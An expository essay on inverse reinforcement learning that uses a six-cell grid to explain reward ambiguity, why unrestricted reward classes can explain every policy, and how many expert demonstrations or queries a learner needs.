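# Learning a reward from demonstrations when every policy is a possible answer

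## What the learner is given and what it has to find

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions by how desirable they are, from the behaviour of an expert who presumably acts to earn that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging into a crowded motorway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but then has to balance that against the distance to the cars in front and behind, mostly by trial and error. Recordings of people merging already exist, and IRL could infer a reward function from them instead.

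Kalman formulated inverse optimal control, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), before Russell posed the IRL problem in its present form, according to *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Econometricians separately developed "dynamic discrete choice" models, which they fit to things like workers choosing between job offers. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that these models coincide with a standard form of IRL.

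How much a learner can infer from a few demonstrations depends on which rewards the designer allows as candidates. If every way of behaving has a candidate reward, the expert's action in one situation gives the learner no information about any other. The expert then has to demonstrate what to do in every situation, and choosing the situations cleverly helps little.

### A grid with six cells

Most work on IRL describes the expert's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. A walker on this small grid illustrates all five.

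| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |

The *states* are the six cells, so n = 6. The *actions* are north, south, east and west, so m = 4. The *transitions* P(y | x, a) give the probability of landing in state y after taking action a in state x. Here every move succeeds, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the walker in place. (Moves in real problems are usually less reliable. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) includes one test grid where a step landed on the intended cell only 40% of the time.) The *reward* r(x, a) is 1 for every step that begins in C and 0 for every other step. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Here γ = 0.9.

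A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action taken (a deterministic policy) or the probability of each action (a stochastic one). Four choices in each of six cells make 4⁶ = 4,096 deterministic policies. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward a walker can expect when starting there and following that policy:

V(x) = E[ r(x₀, a₀) + γ r(x₁, a₁) + γ² r(x₂, a₂) + … ], with x₀ = x.

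The *action value* Q is the same quantity when the walker first takes some chosen action a and follows the policy only afterwards:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) V(y).

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and in each state it takes an action with the highest Q. A walker who reaches C and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best value is therefore 9 in B and F, which are one step away, 8.1 in A and E, and 7.29 in D. In B, going east has a Q of 9, bumping into the north wall 8.1, and going west or south 7.29, so east is the only optimal action. In E, north and east tie. There are also ties in C and D, so eight deterministic policies are optimal for this one reward.

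### The inverse problem and its two sources of data

The learner, the program that does the inferring, still has the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, but no longer has the reward. It also has some record of what the expert did, and it must find a reward that explains that record. This requires an assumption about how the expert chooses actions given its reward. The simplest is that the expert always takes an optimal action. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes by assuming that the expert takes action a in state x with probability proportional to exp(η Q(x, a)), where Q is the optimal policy's action-value function. At η = 0 the expert picks at random, and as η grows, the probability that it picks an optimal action approaches 1.

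The record can come about in two ways. A *demonstration* is a recorded pair of a state and the action the expert took there, or a sequence of such pairs. Kang's lecture note treats the case where the learner has only demonstrations, in a fixed log of states, actions and next states without rewards. Such a log covers only the states on the expert's route. An expert who always starts in D and walks through A and B to C will never show what to do in E or F, however long the recording runs.

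The alternative is a *query*, a question to the expert, which by default is "what would you do in state x?" Lopes and colleagues let the learner start from a small batch of demonstrations and then pick the states to ask about. Choosing the next state based on the answers so far is called *active sampling*. It is usually compared with *random sampling*, which draws the states by chance. Active sampling is meant to save scarce human time, which demonstrations use up, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

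### Keeping track of the candidates

The learner's *reward class* is the set of rewards it treats as candidates, and its *policy class* is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one of those rewards. Suppose the learner on the grid considers only six rewards, each of which pays 1 per step in a single cell and nothing elsewhere. It asks what the expert does in B, and the expert goes east. If experts never err, only the rewards for C and F remain. These two form the *version space*, the set of candidates that agree with every answer so far. One more question, about C or F, would rule out one of them.

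Real experts make mistakes, so most methods assign probabilities to the candidates instead of discarding any that conflict with an answer, as a version space would. A candidate's *prior* is its probability before any answers arrive, and its *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each prior by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the six rewards each have a prior of 1/6 and the expert answers with an optimal action 90% of the time (the rate Melo and Lopes used in their experiments). After the answer "east" in B, the probabilities of the rewards for C and F rise to about 0.41 each, and those of the other four fall to about 0.05 each.

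More usefully, the probability that east is an optimal action in A has also risen from 0.67 to 0.91, even though nobody has asked about A. It rose because both of the leading candidates make east optimal there. This is *generalisation across states*, using the expert's actions in some states to predict the right action in others. It comes entirely from the restriction to six candidates.

### Two kinds of ignorance

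A learner can be ignorant in two ways, which people often confuse because many rewards fit the data in both cases.

Even if the expert has demonstrated every cell, including all the ties, so that the learner has the whole policy, many rewards still fit. Arora and Doshi mention the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Doubling the true reward and adding 5 also leaves the best actions unchanged. Another reward leaves C out and gives 1 for each move that is optimal under the original reward, such as east in B or north in F, and 0 for any other move. On this grid it has the same optimal policies as the original, so no number of demonstrations here could distinguish the two. But if a wall is put between B and C, the best course in B under the original reward is to walk round through E and F, while under the other reward it is to push east against the wall forever,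 earning 1 per step.

Russell noted this ambiguity in 1998. When Ng and Russell gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they began by characterising the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The ambiguity also remains under other models of the expert. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) considered three common models and found that, in each, multiple rewards are compatible with a policy even when the learner knows that policy exactly.

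Demonstrations under different conditions do help. For experts who receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolve the ambiguity with demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the transitions under which the expert gives the next demonstration. In the paper's experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

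The other kind of ignorance concerns the policy itself. An expert who always walks from D through A and B to C never shows what it would do in E and F. Under Lazzati and Metelli's definitions, a demonstrated policy constrains the reward only by having to be optimal in the states that the policy reaches. More data can remove this kind of ignorance completely if the learner asks what the expert would do in E and F, repeatedly if the expert is noisy.

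Lopes and colleagues made this distinction in 2009. They wrote that the first ambiguity is present even with perfect knowledge of the policy, so it doesn't depend on how states are sampled, and they designed their method of choosing queries to address the second. They also pointed out that a learner can be unsure of the reward and still know what to do. If a state offers only one action, every reward leads to the same choice there. A learner can therefore tolerate the first ambiguity if it only has to act on the grid where it was taught, but not if it will use its reward on a new grid, as the wall between B and C shows.

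The argument about rich reward classes concerns the second kind, namely whether the learner can generalize to states where it has seen no demonstration.

### The argument and where it came from

If the six-cell example allows every reward instead of only six, with any number attached to any pair of state and action, then each of the 4,096 policies is optimal for some candidate, because a reward can give a higher value to the moves that policy makes. After the expert answers "east" in B, 1,024 policies remain, and 256 of them go in each of the four directions in A. The split is just as even in every other cell the expert hasn't been asked about. The learner has ruled out three quarters of the policies but learned nothing about the other five cells, so it has no grounds for choosing which of them to ask about next.

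Lopes and colleagues first offered this reasoning to explain a disappointing result. In the last test of what they believed was the first paper to bring active learning into IRL, choosing the states had no apparent advantage over sampling them at random. They attributed this to the combination of a reward with no parametric form and a prior that treated the reward in each state as independent of the rest. They wrote that general rewards have "enough degrees of freedom to yield any possible policy", so any rule for choosing states would do only slightly better than chance. They offered no proof, and their conclusion mentions further experiments to clarify the issue.

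*Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations*, a conference paper by Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010), provided the mathematics a year later. Melo and Lopes credit it with showing that any policy is optimal for some non-degenerate reward, and that when every policy is a candidate, the learner needs enough samples from each state because samples from one state don't help it with the others.

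Melo and Lopes state this explicitly, though not prominently, in the 2013 paper. They had proved that their query-choosing algorithm converges exponentially fast on the right candidate if any two states are connected by a chain in which at most one candidate prescribes different actions in any two neighbouring states. While checking whether IRL problems meet this condition, they observed that a sufficiently rich reward class contains all mⁿ deterministic policies and so violates it. They concluded that, with such a class, letting the learner choose its own queries would reduce the number needed by a negligible amount at best. They cite a related observation by Dasgupta (2005) about classification with two labels. They also took their conclusion as support for choosing rewards or policies from a restricted set, as most IRL researchers already did.

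The 2009 claim had two conditions, a general reward and a prior that does not link the states, but the 2013 statement drops the second. This is fine if the learner must be certain of the whole policy, because it then has to ask in every state as long as every policy has some probability. If a good guess is enough, the prior matters. For example, if the prior gives more weight to policies that take the same action in adjacent cells, learning that the action in B is "east" makes "east" more likely in A, even though all 4,096 policies were possible at the start. Even a prior that looks neutral can favour some policies. Lazzati and Metelli show that spreading probability evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1 does not, in general, spread it evenly over policies.

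### What a practitioner has to decide

Anyone setting up or judging an IRL problem should first write down the reward class and work out which policies it can explain, because a class that looks modest may still explain all or nearly all of them. The resulting policy class determines how many states the expert must demonstrate, and whether the expert has time to do so. If that number is close to n, software that chooses its own questions will probably not help enough to justify the effort, and it makes more sense to work on the candidates. The designer can build the reward from a few features or parameters, or keep the rich class and link the states through a prior or a measure of similarity. Both options let the learner generalise by assuming something about the expert, and the assumption may be wrong. Once the states do constrain one another, it makes sense to decide how to pick the queries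 and what to ask. Finally, the designer should test the learned policy in states outside the learner's data, since a learner with the wrong restriction can match every answer it received and still act badly everywhere else.

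## Working out which policies a set of rewards can explain

If the candidate rewards form a short list, a computer can find the policy class by solving the MDP for each reward and recording which actions have the highest Q in each state. Melo and Lopes build such a table of best actions for each candidate, and keep only one of any two rewards that produce the same table. The six rewards from the grid example, each of which pays 1 per step in a single cell, produce six different tables. Because of ties, each corner reward has eight optimal deterministic policies, and the rewards for B and E have four each. No policy is optimal for two of these rewards, since under each reward the walker stays put only in the cell that pays. The policy class therefore contains 40 of the 4,096 deterministic policies.

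Most reward classes are infinite, so this doesn't work for them. The alternative is to start from a policy and look in the class for a reward that would make it optimal.

### The inverse Bellman equation

Under an optimal policy, the value of a state is the highest Q available there. Putting this into the definition of Q gives the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) max_b Q(y, b).

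Planning means solving this equation for Q when r is known, which is hard work because Q appears on both sides. Solving it for r only takes subtraction:

r(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) max_b Q(y, b).

A designer can use the inverse Bellman equation to compute a reward from any n × m table of numbers, Q.

The table is then the true optimal action-value function for that reward, because only one table can satisfy the Bellman equation for a given r. Suppose two tables did, and let D be the largest absolute difference between their entries. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the reward, so every difference is γ times an average of differences between row maxima, which is at most γD in absolute value. Therefore D ≤ γD, and since γ < 1, D must be 0.

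If the reward can be any function of state and action, the policy class depends only on where the largest entry in each row of a table can be, and that entry can be anywhere, regardless of the other rows.

### A reward for any deterministic policy

Take any deterministic policy π. Set Q(x, a) to 0 for the action π prescribes in x and to −1 for every other action. The largest entry in every row is 0, so the term for the future vanishes and the reward equals Q:

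r(x, a) = 0 if a = π(x), and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the expert on the six-cell grid walks in a circle from A to B, E, D and back to A, and goes west from C and F. The reward is 0 for those six moves and −1 for the other 18. Following the expert's policy gives a total of 0. Any other move gives −1, and later moves can't make up for it because no reward is positive, so the expert's policy is the only optimal one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses the same reward in a one-line proof that any policy is optimal for some reward. For stochastic policies, the reward in the proof is 0 for every action that the policy sometimes takes.

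This reward only restates the policy. Writing it down requires knowing the expert's action in every state, and it doesn't help explain why the expert walks in circles. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call expressing a task as a reward "rather trivial" if the task is just a deterministic policy.

Under a stricter definition, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Rewards are much less flexible by that standard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example with two states, where action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1 from either state. Each of the four deterministic policies can come first under some reward, but rewards can produce only half of the 24 ways to rank the policies without ties. A reward class can therefore be unrestricted when a learner asks what the expert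 would do, but restricted when the learner asks the expert to compare whole policies.

The construction also assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that receives two kinds of reward and tries to maximise the smaller total. If each action adds to one of the totals, the best action can depend on how much of each reward the agent already has. A designer who expects this kind of behaviour has to include the running totals in the state.

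Letting the reward also depend on the next state, as r(x, a, y), does not expand the set of policies that rewards can explain. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, averages such a reward over the possible next states, which reduces it to r(x, a).

### Ties and the all-zero reward

So far, a policy has been in the policy class if it is optimal for at least one candidate reward. This definition is useless when the all-zero reward is a candidate, because every policy is optimal for that reward. A designer with two candidates, "1 per step in C" and "0 everywhere", would get a policy class of all 4,096 policies. A learner that searches for any reward under which the demonstrations are optimal could also return the zero reward every time.

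Deleting the zero reward from the list isn't enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that there are other trivial rewards, and Batra gives a formula for rewards that make every action optimal. Choose any number v(x) for each state and set

r(x, a) = v(x) − γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) v(y).

This is the inverse Bellman equation with Q(x, a) = v(x) for every action a. On the grid, let v be 10 in C and 0 elsewhere. The walker then gets −9 for stepping into C, 10 for stepping out, 1 for each bump against C's outer walls, and 0 for any other move. Although this reward looks purposeful, it gives the walker no reason to prefer any move to any other. Stepping in and out again earns −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, and once inside C, bumping forever is worth 10, the same as leaving at once. Batra also proves the converse, that every reward that makes all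 actions optimal has this form.

A stricter rule avoids the problem by requiring that, in every state, the optimal actions under a reward are exactly the actions the policy takes. The zero reward and others that make every action optimal then explain only a policy that might take any action in any state. The 0/−1 reward still explains the policy it was built for. According to Melo and Lopes, the 2010 theorem of Melo and colleagues provides a non-degenerate reward for every policy, so it doesn't depend on the zero reward.

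With this stricter rule, a deterministic policy counts only if it is *strictly optimal*, meaning that its action is the single best one in every state. If r(x, a) is unrestricted, all mⁿ deterministic policies qualify, which is 4⁶ = 4,096 on the grid. If the expert may be indifferent between actions, we instead count patterns, each of which assigns every state a non-empty set of best actions. There are 2ᵐ − 1 such sets per state and so (2ᵐ − 1)ⁿ patterns, which is 15⁶ = 11,390,625 on the grid. Any pattern can be explained by a reward that gives 0 to the actions in each state's set and −1 to the rest. The reward for C has eight optimal deterministic policies but produces only one pattern.

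### Experts who sometimes choose badly

The same trick works for the noisy expert that Lopes and colleagues assumed, who takes action a with probability proportional to exp(ηQ(x, a)). Take any stochastic policy π that gives every action some probability, and set

r(x, a) = [ln π(x, a) − max_b ln π(x, b)] / η.

These same numbers can serve as the Q table. The most likely action in each state has a Q of 0 and all others are lower, so the future term is again zero and r = Q. Then exp(ηQ(x, a)) is π(x, a) divided by the probability of the most likely action in x, which makes it proportional to π(x, a), as required. If the expert in B goes east 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% of the time, and η = 1, the reward in B is 0 for east and ln(1/7) ≈ −1.95 for each other direction. An action with probability 0 would need a reward of minus infinity, so the policy has to give every action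 some chance.

The zero reward does no harm here. It predicts that the expert picks at random, and a few consistent answers count heavily against it.

A noisy expert also reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. The expert's action probabilities fix the difference between any two Q values in the same state, since Q(x, a) − Q(x, b) = ln[π(x, a)/π(x, b)]/η. Only one number per state remains free, so the rewards that explain π are the one above plus any of Batra's trivial rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) characterise all the rewards that explain a policy for a slightly different expert, who gets a bonus for randomness. For that expert, ln π(x, a)/η is one such reward. But none of this connects one state to another, so even if the learner knows the exact probabilities in B, any probabilities are still possible in A.

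Limits on the size of the reward matter for this expert because, with a fixed η, the size of the reward determines how consistent the expert is. They make no difference for a perfect expert, because a designer can scale and shift the 0/−1 reward to fit any interval. If rewards must stay in an interval of width w, the formula works only when the most likely action in each state is at most exp(ηw) times as likely as the least likely one. With η = 1 and w = 1, that ratio is about 2.7, too small for the expert in B, whose ratio is 7. Later rewards might still explain such an expert, depending on the transitions.

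### Rewards that depend only on the state

Designers often attach rewards to states alone, as in "1 per step in C". This leaves n numbers to choose instead of n × m, and the argument no longer holds.

The inverse Bellman equation has a version for this case. Choose any list of n values V and set

r(x) = V(x) − γ max_a Σ_y P(y | x, a) V(y).

V is then the optimal value function for r. The reward in the current state is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. Oh uses this step to prove Ng and Russell's condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university slides. The expert picks the action with the highest expected V in the next state. The designer can choose V freely, but all states have to use the same V, so an answer in one state can constrain the answers in others.

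In the extreme case, one answer from an expert who never errs and has a single best action settles the whole policy. Suppose there are n states and n actions, and action j leads to state j from anywhere. The best action in every state is then the one that leads to the state with the highest V. For n = 3 there are 3³ = 27 deterministic policies, but only three are strictly optimal for some state-only reward: always 1, always 2 and always 3. In general, n of the nⁿ policies are. If ties count, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible patterns of optimal actions, which for n = 3 is 7 out of 343.

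*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an example in which no state-based reward makes it uniquely optimal to alternate between two particular states, because an agent that can stay in the more rewarding state has no reason to leave it.

On the six-cell grid the constraints are looser. An expert who strictly prefers east in A must value B, the cell to the east, above D, the cell to the south. In E, north leads to B and west leads to D, so the expert won't go west there. But a state-only reward can't distinguish north from west in A, because both moves hit a wall and leave the expert in A. If policies whose moves lead to the same cells count as one, there are 3⁴ × 4² = 1,296 policies. Going through the possible rankings of the six cells shows that 84 of these policies are strictly best under some state-only reward.

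In any finite environment with at least two actions in every state, some policies are not strictly optimal under any state-only reward. For two actions in each of the n states x, let d_x be the list of differences between their probabilities of leading to each state. The entries of each list sum to 0, so the n lists lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and there are weights c_x, not all zero, for which Σ c_x d_x = 0. Suppose a strictly optimal policy takes the first action wherever c_x is positive and the second wherever it is negative. Then c_x times the first action's expected gain in V over the second would be positive in each of those states. But these products sum to 0, so no such policy can be strictly optimal, and neither can one that makes the opposite choice in each of those states.

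These two policies may be the only ones the rewards cannot explain, as is the case with two actions and transitions that have no special structure.

| Environment | Deterministic policies | Strictly optimal for some r(x, a) | Strictly optimal for some r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, action j leads to state j | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| Six-cell grid, counting only where moves lead | 1,296 | 1,296 | 84 |
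| Ten states, two actions that work the same everywhere | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Ten states, two actions, unstructured transitions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,022 |

In the last case, even knowing the answers for nine states usually doesn't narrow down the answer for the tenth at all. A designer who switches from r(x, a) to r(x) to get generalisation might get almost complete generalisation or almost none.

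### The 2009 claim

Lopes and colleagues claimed that general rewards can yield any policy, based on a test on a 10 × 10 grid. The test used state-only rewards, which assign each cell one number between 0 and 1. The claim is true for rewards that depend on both states and actions, which Melo and Lopes allowed in 2013, but false for the state-only rewards in the test.

The argument about A and E also limits the share of policies that can be strictly optimal. In any 2 × 2 block of cells, two diagonally opposite cells share the other two as neighbours, so the argument rules out 2 of the 16 combinations of moves for that pair. The 10 × 10 grid divides into 25 such blocks, which contain 50 separate diagonal pairs. If moves always succeed, at most (14/16)⁵⁰ of all policies, or about one in 800, can be strictly optimal.

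The true fraction could be far smaller, since this ignores every other constraint. But one in 800 of 4¹⁰⁰ policies is still an enormous number, and an answer about one cell rules out only a single move in a cell diagonal to it. So the paper's explanation for why choosing the queries didn't help may be roughly right, even though the claim behind it was too strong.

### Checking a particular policy

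Ng and Russell's condition tests whether a given state-only reward makes a given policy optimal. To keep the notation short, relabel the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ in every state. Write R for the column of n rewards, P_a for the n × n matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* states it, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

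(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means that no entry is negative. The product (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. Multiplying it by P_{a₁} − P_a gives the difference in expected next-state value between following the policy and taking a instead.

R = 0 always satisfies the condition, so the zero-reward problem remains. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that satisfy the condition and have a large total gap in value between the expert's action and the next best.

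A designer who only wants to know whether some state-only reward explains π can work with V directly and look for n numbers such that

Σ_y [P(y | x, π(x)) − P(y | x, a)] V(y) ≥ 1

for every state x and every action a other than π(x). The 1 keeps out the zero solution and excludes nothing else, because any V that gives positive differences can be scaled up until they all reach 1. This is a linear program with n unknowns and n(m − 1) constraints, which standard software can solve quickly even for fairly large n. The discount factor doesn't appear in it, so γ affects which reward explains a policy but not whether a state-only reward can. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, the designer can use Ng and Russell's form instead, with the weights as the unknowns and 1 in place of 0 on the right-hand side for every state.

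There are usually far too many policies to test them all, but the designer can test pairs of states. To check whether action a in x is compatible with action b in y, the designer keeps only the constraints for those two states and runs the program again. If the program has no solution, the answer "a" in x rules out "b" in y. If every combination of actions has a solution for every pair of states, no single answer rules out an action in another state, although several answers together might.

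## Counting how many states must be demonstrated

If a reward class can explain all mⁿ deterministic policies, a learner must see the expert's action in all n states to identify the expert's policy with certainty. A learner that only has to be right in most states needs to see almost as many. Both claims have short proofs. The count changes when the expert makes mistakes or when some states hardly matter.

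### Why every state needs an answer

Suppose the expert never errs and the learner has asked about every state except x. Take any policy π that fits the answers, and let π′ be the same policy with a different action in x. The policy class contains every policy, so it contains both. Experts following π and π′ would give the same answer to every question so far, even if the learner chose each question based on earlier answers, since identical answers lead it to identical questions. The learner therefore makes the same guess about x in both cases, and the guess is wrong in at least one of them.

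Guessing at random doesn't solve this problem. The answers fit m policies, one for each action in x, and the learner's chance of guessing any given action is the same whichever of these policies the expert follows. These m chances sum to 1, so for at least one of these policies the learner guesses correctly with probability at most 1/m.

A Bayesian learner fares no better if it gives all mⁿ policies the same prior. After t noiseless answers about t different states, mⁿ⁻ᵗ policies remain. In any state x that the learner hasn't asked about, each action appears in mⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ of them. The posterior probability of each action in x is therefore 1/m, the same as its prior probability.

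This also holds when the expert makes mistakes. Bayes' rule multiplies a policy's prior by one factor per answer. Each factor depends only on what the policy does in the state that was asked about, so none of them involves x. The same reasoning applies to any prior that treats the states as independent.

Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010) considered the same situation in terms of the reward. In their analysis, an unobserved state does not constrain the solution, because its row in the Q table can hold any numbers.

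### How accuracy grows with the number of answers

After t distinct noiseless answers, the learner knows the right action in t states and has to guess in the other n − t. With a uniform prior over policies, each guess is right with probability 1/m, so the expected share of states in which the learner has the right action is

t/n + (1 − t/n)/m.

With n = 100 and m = 4, 50 answers give 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5%. To find the number of answers for a target share p, solve for t:

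t = n (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

For p = 95% this is 93.3, so the learner needs 94 answers. With two actions per state it would need 90, and with ten it would need 95. These counts are enough to reach 95% on average. After 94 answers, the learner must guess correctly in at least one of the remaining six states to reach 95%, which happens about 82% of the time, so a guarantee requires 95 answers.

Every answer adds the same amount of accuracy, 0.75 percentage points in this example, so the learner can't get most of the improvement from the first few answers and then stop. If a designer plots accuracy against the number of distinct states queried and gets a straight line that reaches 100% only at the last state, they have good reason to suspect that the answers aren't generalising.

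Guessing is easier when the expert is indifferent between some actions. If every non-empty set of best actions is equally likely in each state, a guess is acceptable with probability 8/15 when m = 4, and 90 answers are enough for 95%. But an answer in one state still gives no information about the best actions in another.

### Experts who need asking more than once

Melo and Lopes model a noisy expert by giving all optimal actions in a state the same probability and all other actions a lower one. Suppose each state has one optimal action and three others, and the expert names the optimal action 90% of the time and each of the others one time in 30. One answer about each of 100 states then gives 90% accuracy on average, compared with 100% from an expert who makes no mistakes.

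The obvious remedy is to repeat the question and take the most common answer. Three answers per state, with ties broken at random, raise the accuracy to 97.8%. A third answer can't change the result when the first two agree, so the learner can ask for one only when they differ, which reduces the total from 300 answers to about 219 on average. For 95% accuracy, it can use this method in 65 states and ask once in each of the other 35, which takes about 177 answers.

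Being right everywhere costs more, since the learner has 100 chances to go wrong. If the expert is right with probability p > ½ and its errors are independent, the right action fails to win a majority of k answers with probability at most (2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ. To be right in all n states with probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough that

n (2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ ≤ δ.

The number of answers per state grows with the logarithm of n, and the total with n log n. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 15 answers per state at p = 0.9 and 373 at p = 0.6. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed, since an exact calculation for p = 0.9 shows that 11 are enough.

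All of this assumes the errors are independent. A person who misunderstands the situation in x will probably give the same wrong answer eleven times.

Sometimes the expert's randomness is part of the policy, and the learner must estimate the action probabilities. A natural measure of error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. If the learner uses the frequencies among k answers as its estimates, the expected distance in a state is at most ½√((m − 1)/k), so halving this bound takes four times as many answers.

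| Expert | Goal, with n = 100 and m = 4 | Answers that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Right in 95% of states on average | 94 |
| Never errs | Right in every state | 100 |
| Right 90% of the time | Right in 95% of states on average | about 177 on average |
| Right 90% of the time | Right in every state, with probability 95% | 1,100 |
| Stochastic policy | Expected distance of at most 0.1 in each state | 7,500 |
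| Stochastic policy | Expected distance of at most 0.05 in each state | 30,000 |

Much of this effort can go into choices that hardly matter. Suppose a state has two actions and the noisy expert follows the exponential model with η = 1. If the actions' Q values differ by 2, seven answers are enough to identify the better action with 95% confidence. If they differ by 0.1, the same formula gives about 2,400 answers, even though a single wrong choice in that state lowers the learner's expected return by only 0.1.

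### When rarely visited states matter little

So far every state has counted equally. That is right if the learner must know the whole policy, but most designers care about how much reward the learner earns. Suppose the expert spends 99% of its time in ten of the 100 states. A learner with noiseless answers about those ten is expected to have the right action in 32.5% of states, but it agrees with the expert on more than 99% of the expert's visits.

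But the learner may visit different states from the expert. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never enters, where it has to guess again. Suppose a learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step and earns 1 per step until its first error, then nothing. Over 10 steps it loses about 0.05 on average, and over 100 steps it loses about 4.9, roughly 90 times as much.

Researchers have worked out the consequences mainly in imitation learning, where the learner uses demonstrations to try to earn as much reward as the expert and doesn't have to infer the reward itself. They usually divide time into episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and let the expert's policy change from one step to the next. The learner's shortfall is the expert's expected total reward per episode minus the learner's.

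*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's recorded action wherever there is one. Suppose there are n states and N recorded episodes of H steps each. The expert's chance of being in a state that the recordings don't cover for that step is at most 4n/(9N), averaged over the steps and over possible recordings. If the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning's expected shortfall in reward is at most a constant times nH²/N, which allows for mistakes that throw the learner off course.

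They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case. In their example, the expert's action in any ordinary state leads to a state drawn at random, while every other action leads to a dead end without reward. All but one of the ordinary states come up with probability 1/(N + 1) at each step. Each of these is common enough to matter, but has about a 37% chance of never appearing at a given step in N episodes. A problem can be much easier if a few states come up often and many others almost never do.

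An IRL learner usually knows the transitions, which helps somewhat. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that copies the expert in recorded states and chooses its actions elsewhere so that its movements match a held-out half of the recordings. Its shortfall is at most of order nH^(3/2)/N, but any method's worst-case shortfall is still at least of order nH/N. In the example behind that lower bound, the learner stays in its starting state for the whole episode and earns reward only by taking the expert's action there. Knowing the transitions doesn't help if no recording starts in that state.

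### Queries that depend on where the learner is

The nH²/N lower bound also holds for a learner that can query the expert during its N episodes. In the example, a learner that departs from the expert's advice falls into the dead end and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns the most by following the expert, which gives it the same data as a recorded demonstration.

The learner in this theorem can ask only about the state it is in, so the result doesn't prove that choosing the queries never helps. If the learner could ask what the expert would do in any state at any step, nH noiseless answers would give it the whole policy and a shortfall of zero. With n = 100 and H = 10, that is 1,000 answers. Under the lower bound, a worst-case shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10 takes on the order of 10,000 episodes, and so up to 100,000 answers. A learner that can ask about any state doesn't have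 to wait until it reaches the rare ones, but it still has to ask about each of them.

The dead end is also an unusually harsh assumption, since a driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can normally steer back. A year later, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues studied problems in which one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most μ if the expert's policy takes over afterwards. A learner that queries the expert during its own episodes can reduce its shortfall to order μnH/N. Without interaction, the worst case stays at order nH²/N, even when μ is as small as 1. If H = 100 and μ = 2, the two bounds differ by a factor of 50, ignoring constants.

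The benefit comes from asking the expert what to do in the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Rajaraman and colleagues note that when each state has separate entries in a table, the learner can't infer the expert's action in one state from its action in another. Both bounds remain proportional to n.

Matching a stochastic expert's reward takes fewer demonstrations than matching its action probabilities. The 2020 paper shows that a learner that copies the recorded action frequencies has an expected shortfall of at most order nH² log(N)/N, regardless of the number of actions. Each recorded action is a draw from the expert's policy, so averaged over possible recordings, a learner that copies one acts as the expert would in that state.

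A single set of recordings can give a larger error than that average. Suppose an expert tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. A learner that copies the frequencies in 100 recordings has an average shortfall of zero, but with a typical set of recordings it scores about 0.05 above or below the expert. A designer who has only one set should plan for an error that shrinks as 1/√N rather than 1/N.

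### The size of the policy class

The number n appears in these results because the learner allows every policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a bound that works for any finite policy class Π containing the expert's policy. Their version of behaviour cloning picks the policy in Π that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward per episode lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

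8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/N,

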